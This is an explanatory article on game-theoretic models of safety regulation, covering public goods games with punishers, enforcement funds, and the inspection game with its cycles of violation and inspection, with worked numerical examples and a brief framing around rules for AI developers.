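# Cycles of Compliance and Enforcement in Safety Regulation: Game-Theoretic Models and AI Safety Rules

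## What are public goods games, punishers and inspectors?

Cycles of compliance and enforcement are repeated rises and falls in how often firms break a safety rule and how often somebody checks on them. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. A firm that follows a safety rule spends money on tests, staff and equipment and accepts delays, while much of the benefit goes to neighbours, who are spared accidents, and to rival firms, which share in the public's trust in the industry. A regulator also has to pay inspectors to check whether the firm complied. When nearly every firm complies, inspections find little and seem a waste of money, but when nobody inspects, a firm can save money by cutting corners. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what the other is doing, and their behaviour may never settle into a stable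 pattern.

Game theorists have studied compliance and enforcement with two kinds of model. In a public goods game with punishment, the members of a group fine one another. In an inspection game, one side decides whether to violate a rule, and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. Both models are relevant to new safety rules, including rules for developers of advanced AI, because a rule doesn't protect people consistently if firms obey it only while inspectors are active.

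### The public goods game

*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) describes the laboratory version of the public goods game. In a group of typically four people, each starts with some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot, for instance by two, and divides it equally among all members, including anyone who put in nothing.

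Suppose each player either contributes 1 or contributes nothing. A contributed unit becomes 2, and each player's share of that is 0.5. The contributor has given up 1 to get 0.5 back, a loss of 0.5, and the loss is the same whatever the others do:

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from not contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
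| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Not paying is better in every row. But if none of the four players pays, each ends with 0, when each could have had 1 if all four had paid. The dilemma arises only if the multiplier is larger than 1, so that the group gains from a contribution, and smaller than the number of players, so that the contributor does not. With a multiplier of 5 in a group of four, each unit would return 1.25 to the person who paid it, so contributing would be in that person's own interest.

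A defector is a player who takes the shared benefit without contributing. In regulation, this is a firm that does not comply. The analogy is rough, since real compliance comes in degrees and firms differ in size, but it keeps the most important feature of the game, which is that a firm pays the whole cost of its compliance and receives only part of the benefit.

### Punishers and those who leave punishing to others

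A punisher is a player who contributes and also pays to fine defectors. Under Perc and colleagues' payoff rules, fines from several punishers add up. Suppose each punisher in the group of four takes 0.4 from every defector and spends 0.1 to do it. A defector facing three punishers collects 1.5 from the pot and pays 1.2 in fines, which leaves 0.3, less than the 1 that the same player would have had by contributing.

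If a player who contributes but never punishes replaces one of the three punishers, that player ends the round with 0.5 and each remaining punisher with 0.4, because only the punishers bear the cost of the fines. Game theorists call such a player a second-order free rider. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) explain in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* that these players avoid both punishment, because they contributed, and the cost of punishing others. If a second punisher is replaced in the same way, the defector faces a single fine of 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 a player saves by not contributing, so defecting is again more profitable than contributing.

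Punishers also do badly when they are few, a problem that Traulsen and Hauert (2009) raise in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. In the same example, a lone punisher among three defectors pays 1 into the pot, gets 0.5 back and spends 0.3 on fining the defectors, for a loss of 0.8. Each defector still gains 0.1 after being fined.

So far the players have fined one another after the fact, which is peer punishment. Under pool punishment they pay into an enforcement fund in advance, before anyone knows whether there will be defectors to fine. Perc and colleagues liken the fund to the police and the justice system. The timing affects who bears what. When everybody contributes, a peer punisher has nothing to spend and does exactly as well as a second-order free rider, whereas a pool punisher has already paid the fee and does worse. A regulator that lives on an annual levy resembles the pool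 more than the peers. (Some versions of the game also have non-participants, who stay out of it for a small fixed payoff.)

### Equilibrium, pure and mixed

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The four-player game without fines has only one, in which nobody contributes, because a player who contributed alone would lower their payoff from 0 to −0.5. All four players would prefer that everyone contribute, but that outcome is not an equilibrium because any one of them could raise their payoff from 1 to 1.5 by not contributing.

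Other games have no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action. Consider a firm and an inspector. If the firm complies, the inspector would rather save the cost of a visit. But if the inspector stays at home, the firm would rather violate, which makes a visit worthwhile, which in turn makes compliance worthwhile again. Such a game has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose among their actions with certain probabilities. Across an industry, these probabilities become the violation rate, x, which is the share of firms that violate, and the inspection rate, y, which is the share of inspectors that inspect. A mixed equilibrium is a pair of rates at which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. Firms must expect the same payoff from violating as from complying, and inspectors the same from visiting as from staying at home, because either side would otherwise drift towards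 the better option. Tuyls, Pérolat and colleagues (2018), in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games*, call an equilibrium completely mixed when every available action has a positive probability.

At a Nash equilibrium, no player has a reason to change strategy alone. Firms and inspectors who start elsewhere may never reach one, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) stress in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a mathematical survey of the field. They review a result showing that for every reasonable rule by which players adapt, there are games in which the rule does not lead to a Nash equilibrium. This makes it harder to predict behaviour from equilibria alone.

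### The replicator equation

To follow the path, one needs a rule for how behaviour changes. The standard one is the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i (π_i − π̄)

Here x_i is the share of the population using strategy i, π_i is that strategy's payoff, and π̄ is the average payoff in the population. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. In biology this happens through reproduction. Traulsen and Hauert note that the same equation results in social settings when people copy others who do better, with a probability proportional to the gain they expect from switching. Copying is the natural interpretation for firms, where managers see which competitors are doing well and imitate them without working out an equilibrium or looking ahead.

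One step is easy to compute by hand for a very large population that plays the four-player game in random groups, with 80 per cent contributors, 20 per cent defectors and no punishers.

- A player's three partners include 2.4 contributors on average, and each of those is worth 0.5 to the player. A defector therefore earns 1.2.
- A contributor earns the same 1.2, plus 0.5 back from the player's own unit, minus the unit itself: 0.7.
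- The population average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.8.
- The contributors' share changes at a rate of 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.08 per unit of time, and the defectors' share at 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8) = +0.08.

After a step of 0.1 time units, the contributors' share falls from 80 to 79.2 per cent. Each further step uses payoffs recalculated from the new shares. In this game the contributors' share keeps falling towards zero, and it falls fastest when the population is evenly split.

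In the equation, a strategy that nobody uses stays at a share of zero because nobody can copy it. The shares also change smoothly, without chance events, which is strictly true only of an infinitely large population. Modellers often relax one of these assumptions, either by adding mutation, meaning that players occasionally switch strategy at random, or by using a finite number of players.

### Four ways a population can end up

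Rock, paper, scissors is the usual illustration of long-run behaviour because small changes to the game produce very different outcomes. It has cyclic dominance, meaning that each strategy is displaced by the next. If a win scores 1, a loss −s and a tie 0, an even three-way split is always a rest point, where no strategy's share changes.

When a loss lowers a player's payoff by less than a win raises it (s below 1), the even split is a stable rest point. Hofbauer and Sigmund distinguish two requirements for this stability. Paths that start near the point must stay near it, and they must also move towards it. If both hold, the population may swing after a disturbance, but the swings die out.

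When wins and losses are equal (s = 1), the population moves in closed orbits around the even split. The product of the three shares stays constant, as Traulsen and Hauert show, so the population's starting point determines which orbit it follows. A population that starts at 40, 30 and 30 per cent has a product of 0.036, while one that starts at 60, 20 and 20 per cent has a product of 0.024 and follows a wider orbit. Neither population moves towards the other's orbit. A small shock that shifts a population to a different orbit permanently changes the size of its swings.

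A limit cycle is also a repeating path, but it has no other loops right next to it. If it is stable, the swings return to their old size after a small disturbance. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, the plain replicator equation for three strategies in pairwise games cannot produce a limit cycle. Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, add mutation and find that a stable limit cycle appears once the mixed state loses its stability. An earlier analysis, *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009), finds the cycle when a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it and mutation occurs, but below a critical rate. Without mutation, the same payoffs make the population swing ever more widely, coming close to all rock, then all paper, then all scissors.

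In a finite population, swings like that end in fixation, the point at which everyone uses one strategy and change stops. Traulsen and Hauert calculate that random events alone push the closed orbits of the s = 1 game outward on average, until strategies start to disappear. Even a stable rest point protects against fixation only if there are enough players. They approximate the critical number as 2 + 42/(w(1 − s)), where w is the weight of the game's payoff in an individual's reproductive success. If w is 0.1 and a loss is half the size of a win (s = 0.5), the critical number is 842 players. Smaller populations tend to cycle outward to fixation, and larger ones tend towards the even split.

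A decade of records in which violations rise and fall could come from closed orbits, a limit cycle, or a slow spiral into a rest point. The difference matters to a regulator because it determines the lasting effect of a one-off crackdown. Under closed orbits, the crackdown would permanently change the size of later swings. Under a stable limit cycle, the old pattern would return, and near a stable rest point, the disturbance would fade.

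### One population or two

Players who fine one another belong to a single population. Each can be a contributor, a defector or a punisher, and each can copy any other. A trade association whose members sanction each other comes close to this. A state regulator does not, since an inspector has no option of becoming a chemical plant. Firms learn from firms and inspectors from inspectors, and the model needs two populations with an equation for each. Tuyls and colleagues give the general form, in which the payoffs of each population depend on the mix of strategies in the other. For firms and inspectors with two options each, it reduces to:

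dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff from violating − payoff from complying)

dy/dt = y(1 − y) × (payoff from inspecting − payoff from not inspecting)

The bracket in the first line depends on the inspection rate y, and the bracket in the second line depends on the violation rate x. The factor x(1 − x) appears because firms change by imitating firms that behave differently, which requires some firms to violate and others to comply.

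The number of strategies a cycle requires depends on the number of populations. In one population with two strategies, the state is a single number. The replicator equation always moves it in the same direction from any given value, so it cannot rise through a value and later fall back through it. A cycle in one population therefore requires at least three strategies. With two populations, such as firms and inspectors, two strategies each are enough, because the state is a point on a square and can move in a loop.

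One-population and two-population models also differ in stability. In one population, a mix of strategies can attract nearby paths, as the even split does in rock, paper, scissors when losses are small. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that no completely mixed equilibrium can attract nearby paths in the two-population replicator equations. A modeller who chooses two populations and the plain replicator equation therefore rules out a stable rest point at which some firms violate and some inspectors inspect, whatever the size of the fine.

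## How do punishers and defectors produce cycles in a public goods game?

The best-known cycles appear when players can also stay out of the public goods game, because leaving lets a population escape general defection. If everyone has to take part and the punishers disappear, defectors take over and nothing in the payoffs brings contributors back, so fines alone do not produce a repeating cycle.

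### The optional game and its payoffs

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) added non-participants to the public goods game in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*. In each game, n players drawn at random from a large population are invited to play. Each has already chosen a strategy and cannot change it based on who else is invited. If S of them take part, each contributor pays c into the pot, the pot is multiplied by r, and all S participants share it equally. A non-participant earns a fixed payoff σ outside the game. A lone participant also earns σ, since there is nobody to play with.

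Five years later, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, added punishers, who fine every defector in the group β at a cost of γ per fine. In a group where k players have paid into the pot, p of them punishers, and d players have defected, the payoffs are:

| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Contributor | rck/S − c |
| Defector | rck/S − βp |
| Punisher | rck/S − c − γd |
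| Non-participant | σ |

The non-participant's payoff has to lie between 0, which everyone gets in a group of defectors, and (r − 1)c, which everyone gets in a group of contributors. Joining is then better than staying out if most of the other players contribute, and worse if most of them defect.

Unless otherwise noted, the examples below use the values from the 2007 simulations: n = 5, r = 3, c = 1, σ = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.3.

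### From contributors to defectors to non-participants, and back

Suppose there are no punishers and everyone contributes. Each player in a group of five gets 3 − 1 = 2. A defector who joins four contributors gets 3 × 4/5 = 2.4, so other players copy the defector. As defection spreads, the pot shrinks, and in a group of five defectors everyone gets 0. A non-participant still gets 1, so players start to leave.

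Players return to contributing when most of the population stays out. An invitation to five players then usually produces a very small group or no game at all, and contributing is profitable in a pair. A contributed unit becomes 3 and each player receives 1.5, so the contributor gains 0.5 on the unit whatever the other player does. In a group of three the contributor breaks even, and in a group of five the contributor gets back only 0.6.

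Even in a pair, a defector who plays against a contributor gets more, 1.5 compared with 0.5. Contributors can still have the higher average. If all games are pairs and half the participants contribute, a contributor gets 2 half of the time and 0.5 the other half, an average of 1.25. A defector gets 1.5 half of the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.75. Non-participants get 1, so contributors do best on average and other players copy them.

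This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are combined. Hauert and colleagues illustrate it with two groups of ten and a multiplier of 5. In a group with eight contributors, contributors get 3 and defectors get 4. In a group with two contributors, contributors get 0 and defectors get 1. Across both groups, contributors average 2.4 and defectors 1.6, because most of the contributors are in the group with the higher payoffs.

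As contributors spread, more players accept invitations, the groups grow and defecting becomes profitable again. Under Traulsen and Hauert's payoff formulas for a very large population, with the values used here, contributors earn more than defectors when non-participants make up more than about 46 per cent of the population, and less when their share is lower.

### Why closed orbits need a multiplier above 2

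The smallest possible game has two players, so a contributor gets back at most r/2 of each unit contributed. If r is 1.8, that is 0.9, so contributing loses money in a group of any size. Contributors therefore earn less than defectors at every mix of strategies, and the ratio of contributors to defectors keeps falling. A closed orbit would have to return that ratio to its starting value, so none can exist.

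Contributing still occurs when r is 2 or less. With r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, two contributors who meet get 0.8 each, more than the 0.5 they would get by staying out, so participation can rise quickly when the few participants are mostly contributors. Defectors then spread, and almost everyone stops participating again. Traulsen and Hauert describe the result as brief bursts of contributing between long periods in which nearly everyone stays out.

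When r is above 2, a mixed rest point appears and the population circles around it in closed orbits. At this point all three strategies must earn σ. Each contributed unit adds r − 1 = 2 to the participants' combined income, and participants must average σ = 1 each, so half of them contribute. In the example, the rest point has about 46 per cent non-participants, 27 per cent contributors and 27 per cent defectors.

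Hauert and colleagues found that each strategy's average share over a full orbit equals its share at the rest point, whatever the orbit's size. Every strategy's average payoff over an orbit is σ, which is what the players would have earned without the public goods game. They could have earned twice as much if everyone had contributed. Voluntary participation keeps contributing from dying out, but recurring defection cancels the whole gain from contributing. The paper's title therefore refers to the Red Queen, who in Lewis Carroll's story has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

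The closed orbits depend on how players learn. They follow from the replicator equation, where larger gains attract more imitators. In the same paper's simulations, oscillations were stable when players always copied a better earner but died out when players switched to the best strategy against the current population.

### Deriving the long-run shares

Closed orbits do not last in a finite population. The time until only one strategy is left grows in proportion to the number of players, according to the review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014). The cycle can then continue only if players occasionally try another strategy at random.

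Traulsen and Hauert simplify this enough to calculate by hand. They assume that players always copy whoever earns more, and that mutations are so rare that one strategy takes over before the next mutation occurs. With N players, the mutation rate must be far below 1/N², which is 1 in 10,000 for 100 players. All players then use the same strategy almost all the time, so the calculation only has to cover what happens when a single mutant appears. Each column of the table is a starting state, and its entries are the probabilities of each state that can follow one mutation.

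| State afterwards | From all contributors | From all defectors | From all non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contributors | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| All defectors | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All non-participants | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

- **From all contributors.** The mutant is equally likely to be a defector or a non-participant. A defector earns more than the contributors and takes over for certain, while a non-participant earns less and disappears.
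- **From all defectors.** A non-participant earns more and takes over. A contributor earns less and disappears.
- **From all non-participants.** A lone contributor finds nobody to play with and earns σ like everyone else. Chance decides whether this player goes back to staying out or a second player copies the contributor. Once there are two, they earn more than σ when they meet, and contributing takes over. The probability is therefore 1/2 that the mutant is a contributor times 1/2 that it finds an imitator, or 1/4. A defector may also find an imitator by chance, but two defectors who meet get nothing, so defection does not spread.

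Let C, D and Z be the long-run shares of time in which everyone contributes, defects or stays out. These shares must stay the same from one mutation to the next. The first row gives C = C/2 + Z/4, so C is half of Z. The second row gives D = C/2 + D/2, so D equals C. Since the three add up to 1, the population spends 1/4 of the time with everyone contributing, 1/4 with everyone defecting and 1/2 with everyone staying out.

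Waiting times give the same result. On average, the population stays with contributors for two mutations, with defectors for two, and with non-participants for four, so a full cycle takes eight mutations.

These shares do not depend on the exact values of r and σ, as long as r is smaller than the group and σ lies between the payoffs of all-defector and all-contributor groups. The shares depend much more on the learning rule. In the 2007 model, players are more likely to copy high earners but sometimes copy low earners. Without punishers, Hauert and colleagues calculate long-run shares of 48 per cent non-participants, 39 per cent contributors and 13 per cent defectors. Defectors have a smaller share there because non-participants displace them much more easily than they displace contributors.

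### What punishers change

A defector who joins four punishers gets 2.4 from the pot and pays 4 in fines, which leaves −1.6. Each punisher gets 1.4 after contributing and spends 0.3 to fine the defector, which leaves 1.1. Defection therefore cannot spread while nearly everyone punishes.

This arrangement is weak when there are no defectors, because punishers and second-order free riders then both earn 2. The punishers' share therefore rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift, and eventually falls low enough for defectors to return.

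In a large population where defectors are rare, nearly everyone else earns 2. A defector earns 2.4 minus 1 for every punisher in the group, so defecting earns more only if the four other players include fewer than 0.4 punishers on average. Punishers must therefore fall below 10 per cent of the population for defectors to gain an advantage. The decline would not be noticeable from contributions alone, because everyone still contributes until the first defectors succeed.

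After that, the old cycle resumes. Defectors displace contributors, and non-participants displace defectors. Punishers can then return as easily as plain contributors, because two punishers who meet among non-participants also earn 2 each. Punishing also reduces their payoffs only slightly at that stage, since small groups contain few defectors to fine.

With punishers included, Traulsen and Hauert's calculation has four uniform states, and a mutant adopts each of the other three strategies with probability 1/3. A lone contributor among N − 1 punishers has no advantage or disadvantage, so it takes over with probability 1/N. The population therefore leaves the punisher state with probability only 1/(3N) per mutation. For 92 players, this means one exit in 276 mutations on average, compared with about one in three for each of the other states. The punishers' long-run share is (N + 2)/(N + 8),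 and each of the other three strategies has 2/(N + 8).

| Players in the population | Time with punishers | Time with each other strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 11% |
| 92 | 94% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 0.2% |

With the more error-prone learning in the 2007 model, Hauert and colleagues find that a population of 100 consists of punishers 72 per cent of the time, plain contributors 14 per cent, non-participants 9 per cent and defectors 5 per cent. A lone contributor has a 1 per cent chance of taking over a population of punishers, while a lone defector has an 8 per cent chance of taking over a population of contributors. In their simulations, the population oscillates at first, and then punishers dominate for a long time. Occasionally the punishers disappear through drift, contributing breaks down, and the population oscillates again until punishers return.

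Because random drift starts each breakdown, an enforcement record from such a population would have long quiet stretches of unpredictable length rather than cycles with a steady period.

### When nobody may leave

When participation is compulsory in the same 2007 model, defectors make up the whole population in the long run, even if everyone starts as a punisher. Drift still replaces the punishers with plain contributors, and defectors then displace the contributors. But there are no non-participants to displace the defectors, and a lone punisher among defectors does too badly for anyone to copy.

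As an exception, Hauert and colleagues mention that punishers can prevail in the compulsory game if players switch strategies at random very often. The steady supply of defectors keeps punishers active and stops plain contributors from undermining them. A low but constant level of violation can therefore protect enforcement better than perfect compliance does.

They also tested harsher forms of punishment. Fining contributors who fail to punish made little difference, because punishers can identify them only when defectors are also present, and the three types rarely occur together. When punishers fined non-participants as heavily as defectors, the punishers' share of the time fell from 72 to 40 per cent and the non-participants' share rose from 9 to 28 per cent. Such fines help punishers who are already established, but make it harder for punishers to become established among non-participants.

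The punishers' success depends on the number of players being finite. Traulsen and Hauert point out that in an infinite population the replicator equation gives no clear answer, because the result depends on the starting mix and can change with small changes to the model. The model also leaves out players who fine contributors, which is a serious omission.

### Paying for enforcement in advance

When everyone contributes, peer punishers are hard to tell from second-order free riders. With an enforcement fund, one can tell them apart by checking who has paid into it. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) compare peer punishment with enforcement funds in a game where participation is optional. They point to communities that finance their own enforcement on shared mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries.

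In their version, each contribution goes only to the other members of the group. With r = 3 and c = 1, the members of a group of five still get 2 each if they all contribute. A pool punisher also pays a fee of 0.7 into the fund before the game, and every offender's fine rises by 0.7 for each pool punisher in the group.

In a group where everyone pays the fee, each member gets 1.3, compared with 2 for peer punishers in an equally compliant group. The fund therefore takes about a third of the players' income even in years with no violations.

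If the fund fines only defectors, a player who contributes but does not pay the fee gets 2 among four fee-payers. Not paying brings an immediate gain of 0.7, so the other players stop paying too. This collapse is quick, whereas peer punishers decline slowly through drift. If the fund also fines such second-order free riders, the same player gets 2 − 2.8 = −0.8, and a defector gets 3 − 2.8 = 0.2. Both get less than the fee-payers, so nobody copies them.

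The long-run results for a population of 100 follow from the formulas that Sigmund and colleagues derive for very rare mutations and strict copying of better earners:

| Type of punishment | Time with punishers if they fine only defectors | Time with punishers if they also fine second-order free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | 94% | 94% |
| Pool punishment | 14% | 100% |

If pool punishers don't fine second-order free riders, the population cycles among contributors, defectors, non-participants and pool punishers. It spends 2/7 of the time in each of the first three states and 1/7 in the last. If pool punishers do fine second-order free riders, the cycle stops. Peer punishers gain nothing from such fines because, as in the 2007 model, failure to punish is invisible as long as nobody defects.

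Sigmund and colleagues also let both types of punisher compete in one population. Without fines on second-order free riders, peer punishers dominate about 95 per cent of the time in a population of 100. If the fund fines everyone who does not pay into it, including peer punishers, the pool punishers win even though they earn less. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability. A mutation rate of around 1 per cent destroys cooperation under peer punishment, whereas the fund with fines on second-order free riders withstands much higher rates.

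All of this again assumes that players may stay out. Sigmund and colleagues report that defectors take over when the game is compulsory. In the example, if v is the fee-payers' share of a large population of fee-payers and defectors, a fee-payer gets 3v − 1.7 and a defector gets 3v − 2.8v, even with fines on everyone who does not pay. Paying is better only if v exceeds 1.7/2.8, or about 61 per cent. A few founders of such a fund would lose money among defectors, and no one would imitate them. Doubling the fine lowers the threshold to about 30 per cent, which a few founders would still be far from reaching.

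### Can the fund cover its costs?

Sigmund and colleagues assume that the fund can impose its fines. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, checks whether it takes in enough money to do so. His players sit on a square lattice, play in groups of five with their neighbours and copy neighbours who do better. Nobody can opt out of the game. Each punisher pays a fee into a common fund, and each fine costs the fund as much as it costs the offender.

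In one pair of simulations, the multiplier is 4, the fee is 1, and second-order free riders are fined half as much as defectors. The two simulations look almost the same at first but end differently. With a fine of 1.99 for defectors, second-order free riders drive out all the punishers and then coexist with defectors. With a fine of 2.01, punishers instead drive out all the second-order free riders and coexist with defectors.

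The switch is sudden because punishers and second-order free riders contribute the same amount to the pot and receive the same share of it, and differ only in that punishers pay the fee and second-order free riders pay a fine. Whichever group pays less spreads. When defectors are fined 1.99, second-order free riders pay 0.995, slightly less than the fee, and when defectors are fined 2.01, they pay 1.005, slightly more. The exact threshold therefore follows directly from the payoffs Perc chose. More surprisingly, the fund's balance stays negative as long as any second-order free riders survive, but can remain positive with defectors on up to half of the lattice.

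The second part of that result has limits, because removing the second-order free riders is necessary but not sufficient to keep the fund solvent. Once they have gone, the fund breaks even if the fee times the number of punishers covers the fine times the number of defectors. A heavier fine deters more but also costs more to impose, so the fund can cover fewer defectors. With a fee of 1, defectors can make up at most half the population if the fine is 1, and at most a third if it is 2.

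Perc's model also imposes fines whether or not the fund can afford them. When the balance is negative but some punishers remain, he calls the arrangement conditionally sustainable, because loans or lobbying might cover the deficit. His players interact only with neighbours, which allows punishers to survive even when participation is compulsory. In the well-mixed populations of the earlier models, punishers could survive only if players had the option to leave.

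Enforcement is easier to sustain if it brings in money. In *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game*, punishers who keep part of what they take from defectors can survive with lower fines and higher costs than punishers who keep nothing, particularly under pool punishment.

### Which of these players is like a public regulator?

A public regulator resembles the enforcement fund because it pays for staff, laboratories and offices in advance, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Competitors who report one another are closer to peer punishers. A firm that complies but lobbies against the levy that funds inspections is a second-order free rider.

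The comparison is limited because pool punishers are themselves players and can stop paying as soon as it looks profitable, whereas firms under a statutory levy cannot legally stop. *Institutional incentives in optional public good games* notes that there is no second-order free-rider problem in a model where a central authority, such as the state, applies the incentives. The problem may return in another form, for instance if a legislature cuts the regulator's budget after several quiet years. But legislators do not copy the firms with the highest profits, and the equations above do not describe how they decide.

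A state also does not have to grow out of a few volunteers, so the 61 per cent barrier need not stop it. It does need authority that people accept, and Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) observe in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* that the usual argument for central punishment assumes that a legitimate authority exists. Such authority might arise as it did in a laboratory study by Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), *Building the Leviathan*, where contributors who did not want to punish chose to give their power to punish to others who did.

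Staying out has only a partial counterpart in regulation. A company can give up a hazardous line of business, and if enough companies do so, the remaining ones may find it worthwhile to restore the industry's reputation. But people who live near a chemical plant cannot opt out of the risk of an explosion. Hauert and colleagues note that nobody can opt out of the climate either, and they expect widespread defection there. The option to leave can still help a central authority. *Institutional incentives in optional public good games* considers penalties that are large enough to sustain full cooperation in a compulsory game but too small to produce it when everyone starts out defecting. If participation is optional, the same penalties lead to cooperation from any starting point.

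The largest difference between these models and safety regulation is that punishers in all the models see every defector in their group. Fines then follow automatically. A regulator usually cannot see a violation without paying for an inspection, and must decide how often to inspect firms that may well be complying.

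## Why do violations and inspections rise and fall in the inspection game?

Because inspectors have to pay for every visit, the inspection game can produce cycles even if firms have no option to stay out.

### The game and its equilibrium

A firm that violates the rule, for instance by skipping a test, gains g. If an inspector visits, the firm also pays a penalty p. A firm that complies gets 0 whether or not an inspector visits. The inspector pays k for each visit and earns R for each violation found. R can represent a bonus, a promotion or public credit for the agency.

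| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | firm g − p, inspector R − k | firm g, inspector 0 |
| Firm complies | firm 0, inspector −k | firm 0, inspector 0 |

If the penalty exceeds the gain (p > g) and the reward for a detection exceeds the cost of a visit (R > k), one side wants to switch from any pair of pure strategies, so the only equilibrium is mixed.

If a share y of inspectors inspect, a firm that violates expects g − py and a firm that complies gets 0. These payoffs are equal at y* = g/p. If a share x of firms violate, an inspector's visit is worth Rx − k on average and staying away is worth 0. These are equal at x* = k/R.

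Suppose a firm gains g = 4 from a violation and is fined p = 10 if inspected, while an inspection costs k = 1 and earns the inspector R = 5 if it finds a violation. In equilibrium, 20 per cent of firms violate and 40 per cent of inspectors inspect. Neither side can do better by changing, because a violator's gain of 4 equals the expected fine (0.4 × 10), and an inspector's cost of 1 equals the expected reward (0.2 × 5).

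Each rate has to leave the other side indifferent between its two options, so the violation rate depends only on the inspectors' payoffs, k and R, and the inspection rate depends only on the firms' payoffs, g and p.

### Tsebelis's paradox

A higher fine therefore does not reduce violations in equilibrium. If p doubles to 20, y* falls to 20 per cent and x* stays at 20 per cent. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) made this result central to his attack on the economic theory of deterrence, which assumes that a would-be offender weighs the penalty against a fixed chance of being caught. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, but a driver deciding whether to speed cannot take the chance of being caught as given, because the police respond to how many people speed. Tsebelis calls treating an opponent like the weather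 the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island until he found a footprint.

He accepts that a higher penalty may reduce violations in the short run, but the police then notice that patrols find little and cut them back, and violations return. Rewards for good behaviour also have no lasting effect on violations. If every compliant firm in the example received a subsidy of 2, the expected payoff from violating would have to exceed 2 instead of 0, and firms would be indifferent between complying and violating at an inspection rate of (4 − 2)/10, or 20 per cent. The subsidy would again halve inspections and leave the violation rate unchanged.

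Tsebelis extends the argument to regulated industries, with the agency in the role of the police. He concludes that reducing violations requires changing the agency's payoffs. In the example, either halving the cost of a visit to 0.5 or doubling the reward for a detection would halve the violation rate to 10 per cent. A higher fine is still useful because it keeps violations at the same level with half as many visits.

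In support, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime or to estimate by how much. This support is weak because a real but modest effect would also be hard to detect in noisy crime statistics, particularly since legislators tend to raise penalties when crime goes up, as Tsebelis notes.

### Where the paradox stops

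The result holds only while p is larger than g, so the paradox concerns only penalty increases above that level. With a penalty of 3, a firm that is certain to be inspected still gains 4 − 3 = 1 by violating, so every firm violates. Raising the penalty from 3 to 10 would cut the violation rate from 100 to 20 per cent.

It also requires that R does not depend on p. If the agency keeps half of each fine, doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 raises R from 5 to 10. The equilibrium violation rate then falls from 20 to 10 per cent, because the larger fine makes inspections more rewarding for the agency. The same would happen if inspectors earned more recognition for cases that end in large fines.

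But a reward for detections creates a problem of its own if the agency can announce an inspection rate and stick to it. At a rate just above 40 per cent, every firm complies, and the agency spends about 0.4 per firm and catches nobody. At a rate just below 40 per cent, every firm violates, and the agency earns nearly 0.4 × (5 − 1) = 1.6 per firm. An agency that cares only about detections would therefore choose to keep violations slightly profitable. (A regulator that plans ahead and values compliance itself would choose differently.)

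Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), in *Crime and Punishment*, debate whether a game played once by two players can support the conclusions drawn from it. Bianco wants the game repeated so that the players can respond to each other's past actions, and Ordeshook objects to having only two players. Modelling large populations of firms and inspectors that meet repeatedly partly answers both objections. It still leaves out reputation and planning, because the players just copy whoever is doing better.

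Suppose people compare the results of violating and complying after each period and choose whichever worked out better. In the standard model of such learning, the two populations circle the equilibrium without ever settling there. Tsebelis's account therefore fails, because he argued that such players would end up at the same equilibrium without great powers of reasoning.

### One turn of the cycle

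With the payoffs above, the two-population replicator equations are:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − py)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(Rx − k)

*Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law* (Andreozzi, 2002) uses the replicator model to show that violations and enforcement are likely to oscillate when two large populations play the inspection game.

The signs of the two brackets determine the direction of movement. Violations rise when fewer than 40 per cent of inspectors inspect and fall when more do. Inspections rise when more than 20 per cent of firms violate and fall when fewer do. Suppose both rates start at 50 per cent. Violating then earns 4 − 5 = −1, so violations fall, and a visit earns 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so inspections rise. From this starting point the populations go through four phases:

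| Phase | Violation rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | rises from 3% to 20% | falls from 40% to 19% |
| Alarm | rises from 20% to 53% | rises from 19% to 40% |
| Crackdown | falls from 53% to 20% | rises from 40% to 64% |
| Relaxation | falls from 20% to 3% | falls from 64% to 40% |

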